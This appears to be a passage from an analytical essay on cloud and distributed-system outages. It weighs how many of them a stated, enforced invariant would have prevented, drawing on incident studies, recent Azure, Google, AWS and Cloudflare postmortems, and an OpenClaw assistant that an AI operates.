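In 68% of cases, the broken guarantee dated back to the system's first major stable release, even though around 90% of the failures came more than two years after the software first appeared. ZooKeeper's guarantee about temporary records dates from October 2008, and users were still reporting violations ten years later. Developers introduce bugs when they rewrite old code to make it faster or connect it to new features. Other bugs go unnoticed for years, including one in ZooKeeper that appeared only when a server's clock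 changed unexpectedly and took six years to be noticed.

This is fairly encouraging for anyone who writes rules by hand, because the guarantees that fail most often are basic ones that an engineer could find in the manual.

### Why a written promise goes unchecked

However, the manual is written for people, and some of its promises are too vague to test, such as one that a function "should produce correct results". Others are clear, but no program checks them. For example, Lou and colleagues found no mechanism in ZooKeeper that enforces its promise about temporary records while the system is running. There are also many promises. HDFS 2.10.0 has 162 functions for client programs, 6,306 public methods and 449 settings, and one function may come with several promises.

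Developers do test many of them. In 73% of the cases, at least one existing test covered the promise that failed. But a test runs the program before release, under conditions the developer picked, and developers often write one after a bug to confirm that they have fixed that particular bug. ZooKeeper broke its promise about temporary records in at least four unrelated ways:

- A new record arrived while ZooKeeper was closing the session it belonged to.
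- ZooKeeper updated two pieces of data in the wrong order, so a saved copy of its state missed a change.
- An error handler forgot to reset a counter.
- A server's clock jumped.

A test that reproduces the first bug will pass even if the other three are still in the code. An invariant that compares the temporary records with the open sessions would catch all four, whatever the cause.

Checks inside the running program were mostly too low-level to help. In 51% of the failures, the faulty function already contained some check, typically that its inputs were well-formed. Lou and colleagues estimate that adding more checks of this sort could have detected only 9% of the failures. Checking once is also often not enough, because in 40% of cases the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. For example, HDFS places the copies of a data block on different racks of servers, so that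 losing one rack does not destroy them all. In one failure, HDFS placed the copies correctly when it created the block, but after some machines failed, all the copies were on one rack. A Kubernetes admission check would also miss this sort of fault, because it runs only when someone requests a change.

Better checks look feasible. For 74% of the failures, a checker could have detected the violation using only data from inside a single component. And 86% broke safety properties, whose violation becomes certain at a definite moment. MongoDB has run many invariant checks in production since 2014, and it had the lowest proportion of silent failures. This is only one system, and its total number of failures may not have fallen, because a failed check can turn a silent failure into a crash. Some MongoDB users suffered crashes from failed checks after an upgrade, but its developers preferred to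 fix the bugs and keep the checks.

The share of the 109 failures that broke no stated invariant depends on what counts as stating one. It is 13% if a sentence in the manual is enough, about 27% if there must be a test, and probably close to 100% if there must be a check on the running system, since the failures were silent. Only a check on the running system can stop an operations agent or warn its owners, so the highest figure describes the protection that existed. The 13% estimates the share of failures that would remain if engineers turned every documented promise into a working check. Lou and colleagues built Oathkeeper, a tool that derives some of these checks from old tests.

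### Changes that operators make

These percentages concern software bugs, but an operations agent mostly restarts, scales and reconfigures software that others wrote. The makers of a popular database document its behaviour for thousands of customers. Nobody documents one company's installation this way, and the important facts there may be how many new copies the catalogue program can supply or which two services share a power feed. The proportion of unstated expectations is therefore probably higher than 13% for operators' actions. However, a checkpoint can refuse an operator's request, whereas a check on a bug usually raises an alarm after the damage has begun.

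In 23% of Lou and colleagues' cases, the trigger was a maintenance operation such as an upgrade or the removal of a machine. These operations put the system into an unusual mode that exposes rare bugs. An agent that performs more maintenance than people did will trigger more of those bugs, even if each of its commands is correct.

Google's network postmortems are closer to an agent's work. They cover the networks inside its data centres and the two long-distance networks that link the data centres to each other and to users. Nearly 70 of the 103 failures happened while a management operation was in progress on the failed equipment. These operations include upgrading a router, replacing a part and installing new control software. Google scheduled 58 such operations in a typical week. The operation was not always the cause of the failure. Software bugs played a part in nearly 35 failures, some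 of which happened during a management operation.

Govindan and colleagues conclude that most of the failures broke one or more assumptions that engineers could have written as invariants and tested continuously. This is the most favourable evidence for hand-written rules in any of the collections. One example concerns Google's internal DNS, the service that turns names into network addresses. Several clusters of servers advertise the same DNS address, and routers prefer the shortest advertised path. To let the routers choose by internal distance instead, engineers gave every path the same length:

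> for every shared address a: path length(a) = 3

One service broke this rule and drew all DNS traffic to a single cluster, which caused an outage. The rule is trivial to check, but Govindan and colleagues describe it as "not widely known" and say that many similar design decisions were implicit. In a few other failures, automation shut down every copy of a control program. A rule that at least one copy must be running would have been equally simple.

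Some outages happened even though Google had already stated the relevant rule. Early in the study, operators used a rule of thumb that work was risky if it left less than 50% of a network's capacity, and they had to move services elsewhere before starting risky work. For one job on a cluster's power supply, scheduled to last over 30 hours, they planned to switch off 30% of the network switches at a time. They predicted a capacity loss of about 30% and judged the job safe. The real loss was more than 50% because of how the power and the network were laid out. The limit was sensible, but the check was faulty because it relied on a wrong prediction.

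In another failure, a script upgraded the control software that connected a cluster to two long-distance networks. The script took physical links out of service and brought them back in a carefully planned order. Google had since introduced a logical link that combined several physical ones and needed a slightly different order, so the upgrade cut the cluster off from both networks. The script would have satisfied a rule that enforced the original order.

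One of Google's remedies would suit agents well. An operator meant to take two devices out of service, but a badly configured wildcard (a pattern that matches many names) took out hundreds. A fixed limit on the number of devices would have prevented this, but it would also block the large changes operators sometimes need to make. For changes that could have a wide effect, Google therefore began to require two lists from separate data sources, one of devices to remove and one of devices to keep. The software rejects the change if the lists are inconsistent. This rule catches commands that would do something the operator didn't intend, and nobody has to know in advance which devices matter.

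### Outages in which the obvious rule held

The public outages that Gunawi and colleagues collected give a less favourable picture. They assigned 340 cause labels to the 242 outages with a known cause, because one outage can have several causes. The last column of this table is a judgement about simple rules and does not come from their data.

| Cause | Labels | Could a simple rule express it? |
|---|---|---|
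| Network, power, storage, server or other hardware failure, natural disaster | 111 (33%) | Rarely. A rule can require a backup, but many of these services had one |
| Upgrade | 54 (16%) | Sometimes, for example by requiring a trial on a few machines first |
| Software bug | 51 (15%) | Rarely before the bug is known |
| Configuration | 34 (10%) | Often |
| Traffic load | 31 (9%) | Sometimes, if somebody knows the limit and can predict the traffic |
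| Failure of another company's or team's service | 28 (8%) | Rarely |
| Security attack | 17 (5%) | Rarely |
| Human error | 14 (4%) | Often |

The hardware group is the most instructive. Large providers follow the simple rule that every critical part must have a backup, and Gunawi and colleagues studied why outages continue anyway. They found that a backup helps only if the system detects the failure, switches over correctly and has a backup that works, and that faults at each step had caused outages. One provider monitored its read and write requests but missed a surge in login requests. At an Amazon data centre, a controller failed to synchronise the backup generators. Elsewhere, the primary and secondary network switches failed together. Identical copies can also share the same bug. In one Amazon outage, many storage servers had the same memory leak, and they would have satisfied a rule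 that counted copies until they began to fail.

Configuration errors are better suited to rules, though many involve two settings that are each valid alone. One service gained servers and network capacity, but the load threshold that triggered a protective mechanism was not raised, so the mechanism blocked traffic the service could have handled. A rule against this error has to relate the threshold to the capacity, and its author has to know that one depends on the other. In a 2014 Azure outage, an operator enabled a new setting on the servers for one type of storage, but the tests before release had covered another type. A program could enforce a rule that a setting be enabled only where it has passed its tests.

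By a rough count, 39 of the 242 outages (16%) have the configuration label, the human-error label, or both (34 + 14 − 9, because nine have both). Adding every upgrade outage raises the count to at most 86, or 36%. The upper figure is only approximate because simple rules would not prevent every upgrade failure and would prevent some load failures.

Sometimes the reaction to a broken rule caused the outage. In September 2010, Facebook's servers treated a changed configuration value as invalid and overwhelmed the database by all querying it for a new one. The servers responded to the resulting errors by querying again, which kept the database overloaded. In a similar case at Google, a program that managed bandwidth relied on each block of network addresses coming from one cluster. During an upgrade, a bug elsewhere made some blocks appear to come from two. The program then treated a whole long-distance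 network as failed and moved the traffic of several metropolitan areas to the other long-distance network, which could not carry it all.

Both programs had detected something that looked wrong, and their drastic automatic responses caused the damage. A checker that only refuses a change can do less harm, though it may block an urgent repair. Govindan and colleagues warn that operators of a large network would soon ignore alarms if every violated invariant raised one, and they recommend ranking violations by risk.

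### How often the cause is new

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next incident is of a kind not yet on file. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar figure, measured at Microsoft. Experienced engineers categorized 653 incidents by root cause, all from one year of an email service that delivers over 150 billion messages a day. In 163 of the incidents, or 25%, the category was one the engineers had not seen before.

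If the team had written a perfect rule immediately after the first incident in each category, the rules would have stopped at most 75% of the incidents. In practice they would have stopped fewer, because 93.8% of the recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. One category, in which a network problem left messages stuck in queues, occurred 22 times within a week. Another, in which a customer had entered an invalid setting, occurred 11 times in 15 days. A monthly review of the rules would have been too late for both. The categories are quite specific, though, and fewer incidents would have counted as new if they had been broader.

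Chen and colleagues describe ten of the categories, which together account for 108 incidents. Simple rules could plausibly have covered four of them:

- exhausted network ports (27 incidents)
- invalid customer settings (11)
- an invalid certificate that replaced a good one (3)
- full disks (2)

That makes 43 incidents, or 40%. Adding queues that grew past their limit (6) and spammers who opened too many connections (11) raises the share to 56%. The rest were bugs in new code, network problems, a configuration service that could not update its settings, and a type of attack the engineers had never seen. Chen and colleagues picked these categories as examples, so they are not a random sample of the year's incidents.

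Several of these rules would only warn of trouble. In one case of port exhaustion, a single process held 14,923 of the machine's 15,276 open sockets (connection endpoints) of one type. A limit on sockets per process would have revealed the problem, but the process didn't go through any checkpoint that could have blocked it from opening more, so an operator would still have had to respond.

*What Bugs Cause Production Cloud Incidents?* (2019) examines the bugs behind incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to a passage Mytton quotes in a review of cloud outages, 13% were timing bugs and 7% were wrongly set constants. A rule can check a constant if somebody knows its correct range. Timing bugs are much harder to check, since many involve two operations that are each correct but conflict when they touch the same data at the same time.

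### Reading incident reports with language models

Reading a few hundred reports by hand takes months, so researchers have started to use language models. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*. Two people labelled 460 of the reports, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then had six models attempt to extract the same information.

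The better models averaged roughly 75% to 95% accuracy, depending on the provider, on basic facts such as the service, the place and the time. They were less accurate on causes. Chu and colleagues could test how well models identified the category of root cause only on Microsoft's reports, because Amazon and Google do not disclose detailed causes in theirs. The best result on the 95 labelled Microsoft reports was 74%, and most results were in the sixties. Chen and colleagues reached a similar figure, up to 77%, on the email incidents, although their model had to infer the cause from internal diagnostic data.

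Accuracy of 74% is too low for counting the rarer causes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outages come from configuration errors, and a model labels 74% of all reports correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong labels. It finds 74 of the 100 and wrongly adds about 39 others. The total of 113 is close to the true 100, but about a third of the outages counted had other causes. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

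However, a better model cannot supply a cause that the provider left out. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) considered nine companies and services as sources of public reports for *CloudIR-Bench*. They rejected three because most of the reports lacked detail on causes and repairs, and Amazon because it had published only 17 detailed reports. From the other five they collected 950 reports, 911 of which included a root cause. Even people differed over which passages to extract. Agreement between two annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was about 0.9 on the summary, cause and repair in Microsoft's and Google's reports, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and the software company Atlassian.

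*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) applied a stricter standard and accepted only the 90 of 289 reports that clearly described the system, the failure, the symptoms and the timeline. Even these often left out which components the system had and how they interacted, so *SLS-BENCH* used a language model to invent plausible details. This is reasonable for generating realistic logs to test AI agents, but invented details cannot show which rules a real outage broke.

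One of Tran and colleagues' reports shows how little information a correct label may contain. On 27 April 2022, Gmail delivered some customers' messages late or not at all for an hour and five minutes. Google explained that a configuration change meant to improve performance had adversely affected how Gmail managed traffic. A model that answered "configuration change" would be right, but Google's explanation doesn't include which setting changed, whether its new value broke any limit or whether Google had a rule about it. None of the ten fields that Chu and colleagues extract covers the rules in force either. Asking for these rules in every postmortem would help more than using a better model to read the postmortems, because an engineer who has just repaired a service can find out in minutes which checks ran and what they returned.

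### A range for each collection

The table gives the share of outages that a simple rule could have expressed with hindsight, and the resulting lower limit on the share that broke no stated invariant. The high end of each range is a judgement, so each limit is only as reliable as the reasoning beside it. No limit can be derived where a source gives only "most" or "more than a fifth".

Google's collection is the most relevant to operations agents, because operators were changing the equipment in about two thirds of the failures. It is also the most favourable to rules, and it sets no lower limit. The public outages set the highest lower limit, partly because large services with backups tend to make the news when the backups fail too. All the ranges are for rules written by people who knew what had gone wrong, so coverage of future outages would be lower.

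| Collection | Outages counted | A simple rule could have expressed | Broke no stated invariant | Judgement behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 109 silent software failures | 9–87% | at least 13% | The low end counts only extra sanity checks. The high end counts every documented promise, however vague |
| Govindan and colleagues | 103 Google network failures | more than 50% | no limit | Their own assessment, "most". Many of the assumptions were implicit |
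| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 public outages with a known cause | 16–36% | at least 64% | The low end counts configuration and human error. The high end adds every upgrade |
| Li, Liang and colleagues | 78 public outages with a known cause | more than 20% | no limit | Counts human mistakes, including wrong settings, and assumes that rules could express them all |
| Chen and colleagues | 108 email incidents in ten example categories | 40–56% | at least 44% | The low end counts ports, settings, certificates and disks. The high end adds limits on queues and connections |

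## Recent cloud outages tested against the rules that existed

Cloud operators' own reports on large outages sometimes state which checks ran and what they returned, details that most postmortems omit. Six outages between June 2025 and September 2026, at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Cloudflare, have reports detailed enough to sort the outages into the four kinds. Each outage broke several expectations at once. The sorting favors rules, because an outage counts as an unenforced rule or a faulty check if any stated rule would have stopped it had that rule worked.

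### A check on one device at a time

On 23 July 2026, Microsoft was about to repair a single optical device in its West US region. Its maintenance software first works out which devices a repair affects, and a defect in this step expanded the job to every optical device on the links out of one data centre. A safety check was then supposed to confirm that at least one of the data centre's two redundant paths would stay open. It examined each device separately, found each removal harmless and approved the job. The routes disappeared at the same time, and traffic could no longer enter or leave the region.

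In his Surfing Complexity post *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein quotes Microsoft's final review, which states that nobody had designed the system to handle a whole data centre's devices in one request.

Let U be the set of open paths and D the set of paths that a job would close. The rule requires that at least one path remains:

> |U ∖ D| ≥ 1

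A check on single removals tests something else:

> for every d in D: |U ∖ {d}| ≥ 1

Suppose the paths are A and B, and the job closes both. Closing either one alone would leave the other, so the second condition holds. Closing both leaves no path, so the first condition fails. The same gap exists for any required minimum. If n copies are running and at least m must remain, the single-item check passes whenever n − 1 ≥ m, however many copies the request removes. Removing k copies is safe only if n − k ≥ m.

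Any part of a safe removal is also safe, but two safe removals may be unsafe together. This is true of every rule about a minimum or a shared total, including the budget that two agents could jointly overspend in Sterling's example. Checking each item separately is enough when the rule concerns each item alone, such as a rule that every device must require a password.

Microsoft could test the whole request at once, or close one path at a time and recount the open paths before each step, as Kubernetes does with a disruption budget. The recount must check routes, because the physical links still looked healthy after the routes had gone. A program that counted working links would have found both paths open.

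This outage is a clear case of a faulty check, because Microsoft had the right rule and ran a check on it. The outage affected customers for 4 hours and 57 minutes, according to Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*. Microsoft's automatic rollback detected the failed devices and repeatedly tried to restore them, but it needed the connection that the job had cut. Engineers began their own rollback three hours into the outage. Microsoft has since promised better validation and change-management controls, according to Petri's *Microsoft: West US Azure Outage Was Caused By Network Maintenance Error*.

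### Health checks that were too lenient and too strict

Two more Azure outages came from health checks, the automatic tests of whether a copy of a program is working. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) has a full review of both.

The outage of 30 September affected gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure. An ExpressRoute gateway runs as redundant instances, and Azure is meant to update one, wait until it is healthy and then update the next. That evening, restarted instances counted as healthy before they had loaded their routing configuration. The updater then restarted their partners, which left some gateways with no working instance. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch the configuration, these gateways fell back on a saved copy of the last working one. This is another case in which Azure had a rule, here about the order of updates, but the check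 behind it was faulty.

The gateways could not fetch their configuration because the service that hands it out was overloaded. A temporary restriction had paused a large group of updates, and when it expired they resumed almost together, although Azure's updates are supposed to go out in stages. An earlier change had also made each configuration request slower. The number of requests in progress at any moment is

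> requests per second × seconds per request

Suppose the service can handle 100 requests at once and normally has 50 in progress. A 60% rise in requests brings that number to 80, and a 50% rise in the time per request brings it to 75. Together they bring it to 120. A reviewer who examined each change separately would have approved both, much as the West US check approved each device.

The outage lasted from 20:30 to 02:15 UTC and reached at least 33 regions. Microsoft planned to resume the paused updates in stages from October 2026. The stricter health check, which fixes the specific fault that disconnected customers, is due in March 2027.

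A day earlier, in the Sweden Central region, a health check had been too strict. At 09:38 UTC, Microsoft began a routine deployment that emptied the caches of an internal service during the busiest hours. Two further defects made most lookups bypass the cache. Traffic to a backend service rose to about 20 times its normal level, and the backend's instances ran out of network connections. The health check required each instance to reach the database, so instances that could not open a new connection failed it and restarted, which left fewer instances to carry the load.

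The database itself was fine. Engineers added instances, processing power and memory, but this did not help. At 15:40 they removed the database from the health check, and the service recovered 18 minutes later, almost six hours after customers first noticed errors.

No rule stated in Microsoft's review would have prevented this outage. The health check enforced its condition exactly as written. The outage violated the expectation that a problem outside the instances should not restart all of them, and nothing in the review suggests that anyone had written that expectation down. The outage therefore belongs with the unstated expectations, although it would belong with the uncoded ones if an internal guideline had stated the expectation.

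The rule "a health check must test everything the program needs" would have prevented the outage of 30 September, but roughly the same rule prolonged the outage of 29 September. The right rule depends on what a failed check triggers. A missing dependency is a good reason to delay the next update but a poor reason to restart the program, because a restart does not repair the dependency. Kubernetes therefore has separate checks for whether a copy of the program is ready to receive traffic and whether to restart it.

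### Data that skipped the staged release

Google followed its rule on staged releases and still had a worldwide outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reprints Google's report. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks each API request against quotas and access policies. It released the code region by region, but the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. None arrived during the release, so the stages didn't test the feature.

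On 12 June, someone saved a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it read the blanks. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40. The largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once.

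Google's practice was to put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for a few internal projects first. According to the report, a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. This code had no flag and nothing enforced the practice, so the outage counts as an uncoded expectation if somebody had written the practice down. Google promised to enforce flags on all changes to critical programs and to roll out global data in stages, even when the business urgently needs it everywhere.

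Google's staging rule applied to code, but a data change triggered the outage. An operations agent that edits policies or settings could do the same damage while complying with every rule on releases, because it would not be releasing any software.

### A check that went out of date

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that manages DynamoDB's network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers that should receive traffic. Three programs called Enactors, in separate locations, each apply the latest plan.

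An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor passed the check and then fell far behind. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor's clean-up deleted even though it was now live. DynamoDB's address no longer resolved, and the automation could not repair it.

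If n(t) is the number of the plan in force at time t, the slow Enactor tested whether

> p > n(t₀)

when it began with plan p at time t₀. The rule needed the same condition at the later time t₁, when it wrote the plan. This was a faulty check, because its answer was correct when the Enactor asked and wrong when it acted.

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a small model with one Planner and two Enactors and added the invariant that the active plan must never be deleted. Spin, a program that tries every possible order of steps, found a violation. The fast Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slow one then applies plan 3, and the fast one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3, which is now the active plan. Younas removed the fault by making the steps indivisible, and acknowledges knowing the answer in advance.

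A check of a correct invariant can still pass if the model of the system is wrong. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) started from a ChatGPT translation of Younas's model into TLA+, another language for specifying systems. The translation treated an Enactor's work as one step, so no violation could occur. The violation appeared only after the work was split into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. An engineer who had written the correct invariant before the outage, but modeled an Enactor's work as one step, would have found no violation. Running that work as one indivisible step also has a drawback, because other work has to wait while a slow update finishes.

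Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The system that starts new virtual machines had a backlog it could not clear, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, load balancers ran health checks on new machines before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed the checks, and the load balancers removed working capacity until engineers disabled these automatic removals. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove after failed health checks, which is the kind of limit on a total that West US lacked.

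### A violation that the check did catch

On 18 November 2025, a check in Cloudflare's bot-scoring program worked, but the program's response to it caused an outage. Cloudflare carries web traffic between visitors and its customers' sites, and the program scores requests for how likely they are to come from a bot. It reads a file of features, the traits that its machine-learning model uses. A database query generates this file every five minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), the program had a limit of 200 features and normally used about 60.

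At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed permissions on the database. The query began to return duplicate rows from a second set of tables, because whoever wrote it had assumed that only one set would be visible. The resulting file exceeded the scoring program's limit of 200 features and went out to the whole network. The program checked the limit but crashed, because nobody had written code to handle a file that exceeded it. Good and bad files alternated while the database change was still spreading, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. They restored an old file at 14:30.

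The limit was a stated rule, but nothing checked the file against it before the file was sent to every machine. The outage therefore involved an unenforced rule and an underlying, unstated expectation about the query.

Bertrand Meyer (2025), who created the programming language Eiffel, argues in *CloudFlare outage* that the outage violated an invariant, and that engineers who use Eiffel state such conditions, monitor them and catch violations. Cloudflare's program did monitor the condition, but it had no planned response to a violation, and the right response is not obvious. Cloudflare's older proxy software kept running with the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors.

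Cloudflare finished a programme of repairs in 2026. Its programs now keep the last working configuration when they cannot read a new one, and most configuration changes go out in stages with automatic rollback. Engineers also wrote a rule book, the Codex, which AI reviewers apply to every code change. One rule allows `.unwrap()`, the Rust instruction that crashed the scoring program, only in tests and build scripts. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the November outage and a second one on 5 December 2025.

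The December outage is a useful test because it came after the first lessons and before most of the repairs. According to Cloudflare's report, as discussed in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), engineers were increasing how much of each request the firewall examines, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of firewall rule before, and old code failed on a missing value. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

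A limit on the size of the feature file, the most obvious rule to write after the November outage, would not have helped in the December outage. Staged release probably would have limited the damage, but Cloudflare had not finished it, having planned it after November. Its November list of repairs also included more kill switches.

### Rules that a careful author would have written

After an outage, it is easy to write a rule that would have stopped it, because we now know which of the hundreds of rules that looked equally worthwhile the day before was needed. To make the test fairer, this table records what reason an author had to write each rule beforehand and which legitimate changes the rule would have blocked. These entries are judgements based on the operators' reports.

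| Outage | Rule | Reason to write it beforehand | Legitimate changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure West US | Test all removals in a request together | The rule on two paths existed, and Google had described a similar accident in 2016 | Almost none, apart from deliberately disconnecting a data centre |
| Azure gateways | Load the routing configuration before the next instance restarts | A looser version existed | None, but updates, including security updates, take longer |
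| Azure Sweden Central | Restart only a few instances at a time | Disruption budgets already limit planned removals in this way | Some restarts that would have cured a fault |
| Google Cloud | Spread policy data region by region | Google already released code this way | None, but quotas differ between regions for a while |
| AWS | Never leave a live service without an address | It resembles the ordinary minimum number of copies | Only the retirement of a service |
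| Cloudflare | Keep the old file if the new one exceeds the limit | The limit existed | None until the model legitimately needs more than 200 features |

The AWS rule in the table differs from the one Younas wrote. Someone would think of "The active plan must never be deleted" only if they already suspected the clean-up. Writing "A live service must have an address" requires no knowledge of Planners, Enactors or their timing, and that rule would also stop other faults with the same effect. It would probably have left DynamoDB running on an old plan, which is far better than having no plan. But the check and the deletion must form one indivisible step, or the result of the check could be out of date by the time of the deletion, as happened with the Enactor's check.

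It is less clear that anyone would have thought to protect this system. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a post to a mailing list for TLA+ users, Felipe suggests that checking and then updating address records had worked for so long that nobody saw a danger in it. This is an outsider's opinion, but it fits the other cases. In three of the six outages, engineers had stated the right rule but tested a weaker condition. One check looked at each device separately instead of all of them together, another tested whether something had started instead of whether it was ready, and a third tested whether something was newer at the beginning instead of at the end. A faulty check therefore often contains an unstated expectation. Reviewers who asked only whether Microsoft had a rule on redundant paths, and whether the check ran, would have found nothing wrong.

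Cloudflare's limit of 200 features was more than three times the number in use, and the file came from the company's own database, so an author could reasonably have judged that the file needed no further protection. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) asks readers to assume that the programmer's decision made sense at the time, since Cloudflare's report does not explain it.

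Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* argues that organisations need not depend on an engineer happening to think of the right danger. It applies a deliberately quick version of Leveson's STPA to produce 11 groups of questions. One question is whether Cloudflare passes or rejects requests when it has a problem processing them, and another is whether the feature file has a proper specification. Both bear directly on the outage. Two others did not apply, because bot scoring happens while the request waits. This is a good result for a short exercise, but the author already knew which part of Cloudflare had failed. A team working before the outage would have had to ask the same questions about every part of the network.

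The rules in the table block few changes because hardly anyone wants the states they forbid. Delay is a bigger drawback. Cloudflare generates 288 feature files a day and distributes them quickly because attackers change tactics quickly. If each file spent an hour in a staged release, 12 would be in progress at once, and the network would be using defences up to an hour old. A person could not realistically approve every file.

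Enforcing rules on exposure can cause much more disruption. An earlier entry in Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 2 February 2026. A recurring job was enforcing a rule against anonymous access to stored data. Some of Microsoft's own storage accounts have to allow such access because customers' virtual machines download add-on software from them. A data synchronisation fault caused the job to block anonymous access to these accounts too, and the block quickly reached all public regions. Customers had trouble creating or scaling virtual machines for almost five hours. When access returned, the backlog of requests overwhelmed another service in two regions until the next morning.

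Almost any careful author would write the rule against anonymous access. But the rule had legitimate exceptions, and the failure was in the list of exceptions. An author who bans public databases for an operations agent will need a similar list, and somebody will have to keep it correct.

### Hochstein's conjecture

Several of these outages began while engineers were repairing something, or spread through a mechanism meant to prevent outages. Hochstein had noticed this pattern earlier, in another Surfing Complexity post, *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*. He proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention to mitigate a minor incident or unexpected behaviour in a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability.

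Hochstein gave three examples, all from Amazon. In 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system caused an outage of S3, Amazon's file storage. In 2015, healthy DynamoDB servers took themselves out of service by following a protocol presumably meant for fault tolerance. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers leaked memory.

Three of the six recent outages fit well. In Azure's West US outage, engineers were repairing a device when both the analysis of the repair's scope and the safety check went wrong. Health checks caused much of the damage in the other two Azure outages. The remaining three outages fit only under a loose definition of a system's main purpose. AWS runs three Enactors for resilience, but their job is to direct traffic. Google's Service Control enforces quotas and policies. Cloudflare's bot scoring protects its customers' sites, but Hochstein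 remarks that it is a product the company sells, not an internal safeguard.

Outside the six, Cloudflare's kill switch in December is a very clear example. Willison's *10 posts tagged “postmortem”* quotes OpenAI's account of another, from December 2024. OpenAI had installed a new service to collect measurements from its systems, and the service overloaded the Kubernetes API servers in most of OpenAI's large clusters.

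The word "involve" makes the conjecture easy to satisfy. Hochstein lists seven contributors to the West US outage. Suppose that each contributor to an outage has a 20% chance of being a repair or a safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the seven fits is then

> 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%

Most outages this complex would match the conjecture even if repairs and safeguards were no more dangerous than anything else. Testing it properly would require knowing what share of all the changes and programs in these systems are repairs or safeguards, and no operator publishes that figure.

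Nor were the cases chosen at random. They are large outages with unusually detailed reports, and some are well known precisely because a safeguard failed. AWS lists only seven event summaries from August 2019 to October 2025. It would also be a mistake to read a trend into the two Azure outages on consecutive days or the two at Cloudflare within three weeks. Hochstein works out that if 12 plane crashes fell at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be

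> 12! ÷ 12¹² ≈ 0.005%

so some clustering is almost certain. In January 2026 Hochstein tried a test without hindsight. Before Verizon had explained an outage of its phone network, Hochstein (2026), in *Verizon outage report predictions*, predicted that planned maintenance would turn out to be a contributing factor. A series of such predictions, scored against the operators' later reports, would be much better evidence than examples collected afterwards.

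The conjecture could be true even if safeguards prevent far more outages than they cause. Suppose a service would have 100 outages a year without safeguards, and that they prevent 96 and cause 6 new ones. Safeguards would then cause 60% of the 10 remaining outages, despite having cut the total by 90%. Hochstein accepts that protective systems help much more than they hurt, and a later post, Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, describes the original conjecture as speculation.

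Even in this weaker form, the conjecture matters for operations agents, because much of their work is intervening to mitigate minor incidents. A program that enforces invariants on an agent is itself a safeguard, and its design affects how much harm it can do. As at Facebook in 2010, the safeguards that caused the most damage in these outages acted on the results of their own checks by restarting instances, withdrawing capacity or closing storage accounts. An enforcement program that can only refuse requests cannot do this kind of damage.

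## Incidents in systems that AI agents run or change

Operators rarely publish the rules that were in force when their systems failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives them for a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. The assistant answers its owner's messages on WhatsApp and Discord, stores notes and sends daily digests. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and uses language models from eight providers. Wu develops and operates it with Claude, Anthropic's model, so AI both runs the system and changes it. By 11 June 2026 the system had 4,286 unit tests. It also had 90 invariants, which a program tested daily with 827 checks.

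Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents, all of them silent failures. In one, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated it as a scratch file, but the software that runs the agent reserves that name. If the file contains any text, the software instructs the model to reply with a short code when nothing needs attention, and another component strips that code from outgoing messages. The owner received no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed. In another incident, a new analysis job passed its tests and was registered but never ran, because nobody had added it to the Mac's schedule.

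### An audit of fifteen incidents

Midway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents. For each one, Wu asked whether the checks could have caught it as they stood beforehand, why they had not, and whether the rules added since would block the same class of failure. The results were:

- The existing rules would have fully caught none of the 15.
- They would have given partial warning of two.
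- Twelve of the misses lay in a dimension that no rule had considered.
- The later rules would block at least half of the failure class in 13 cases.

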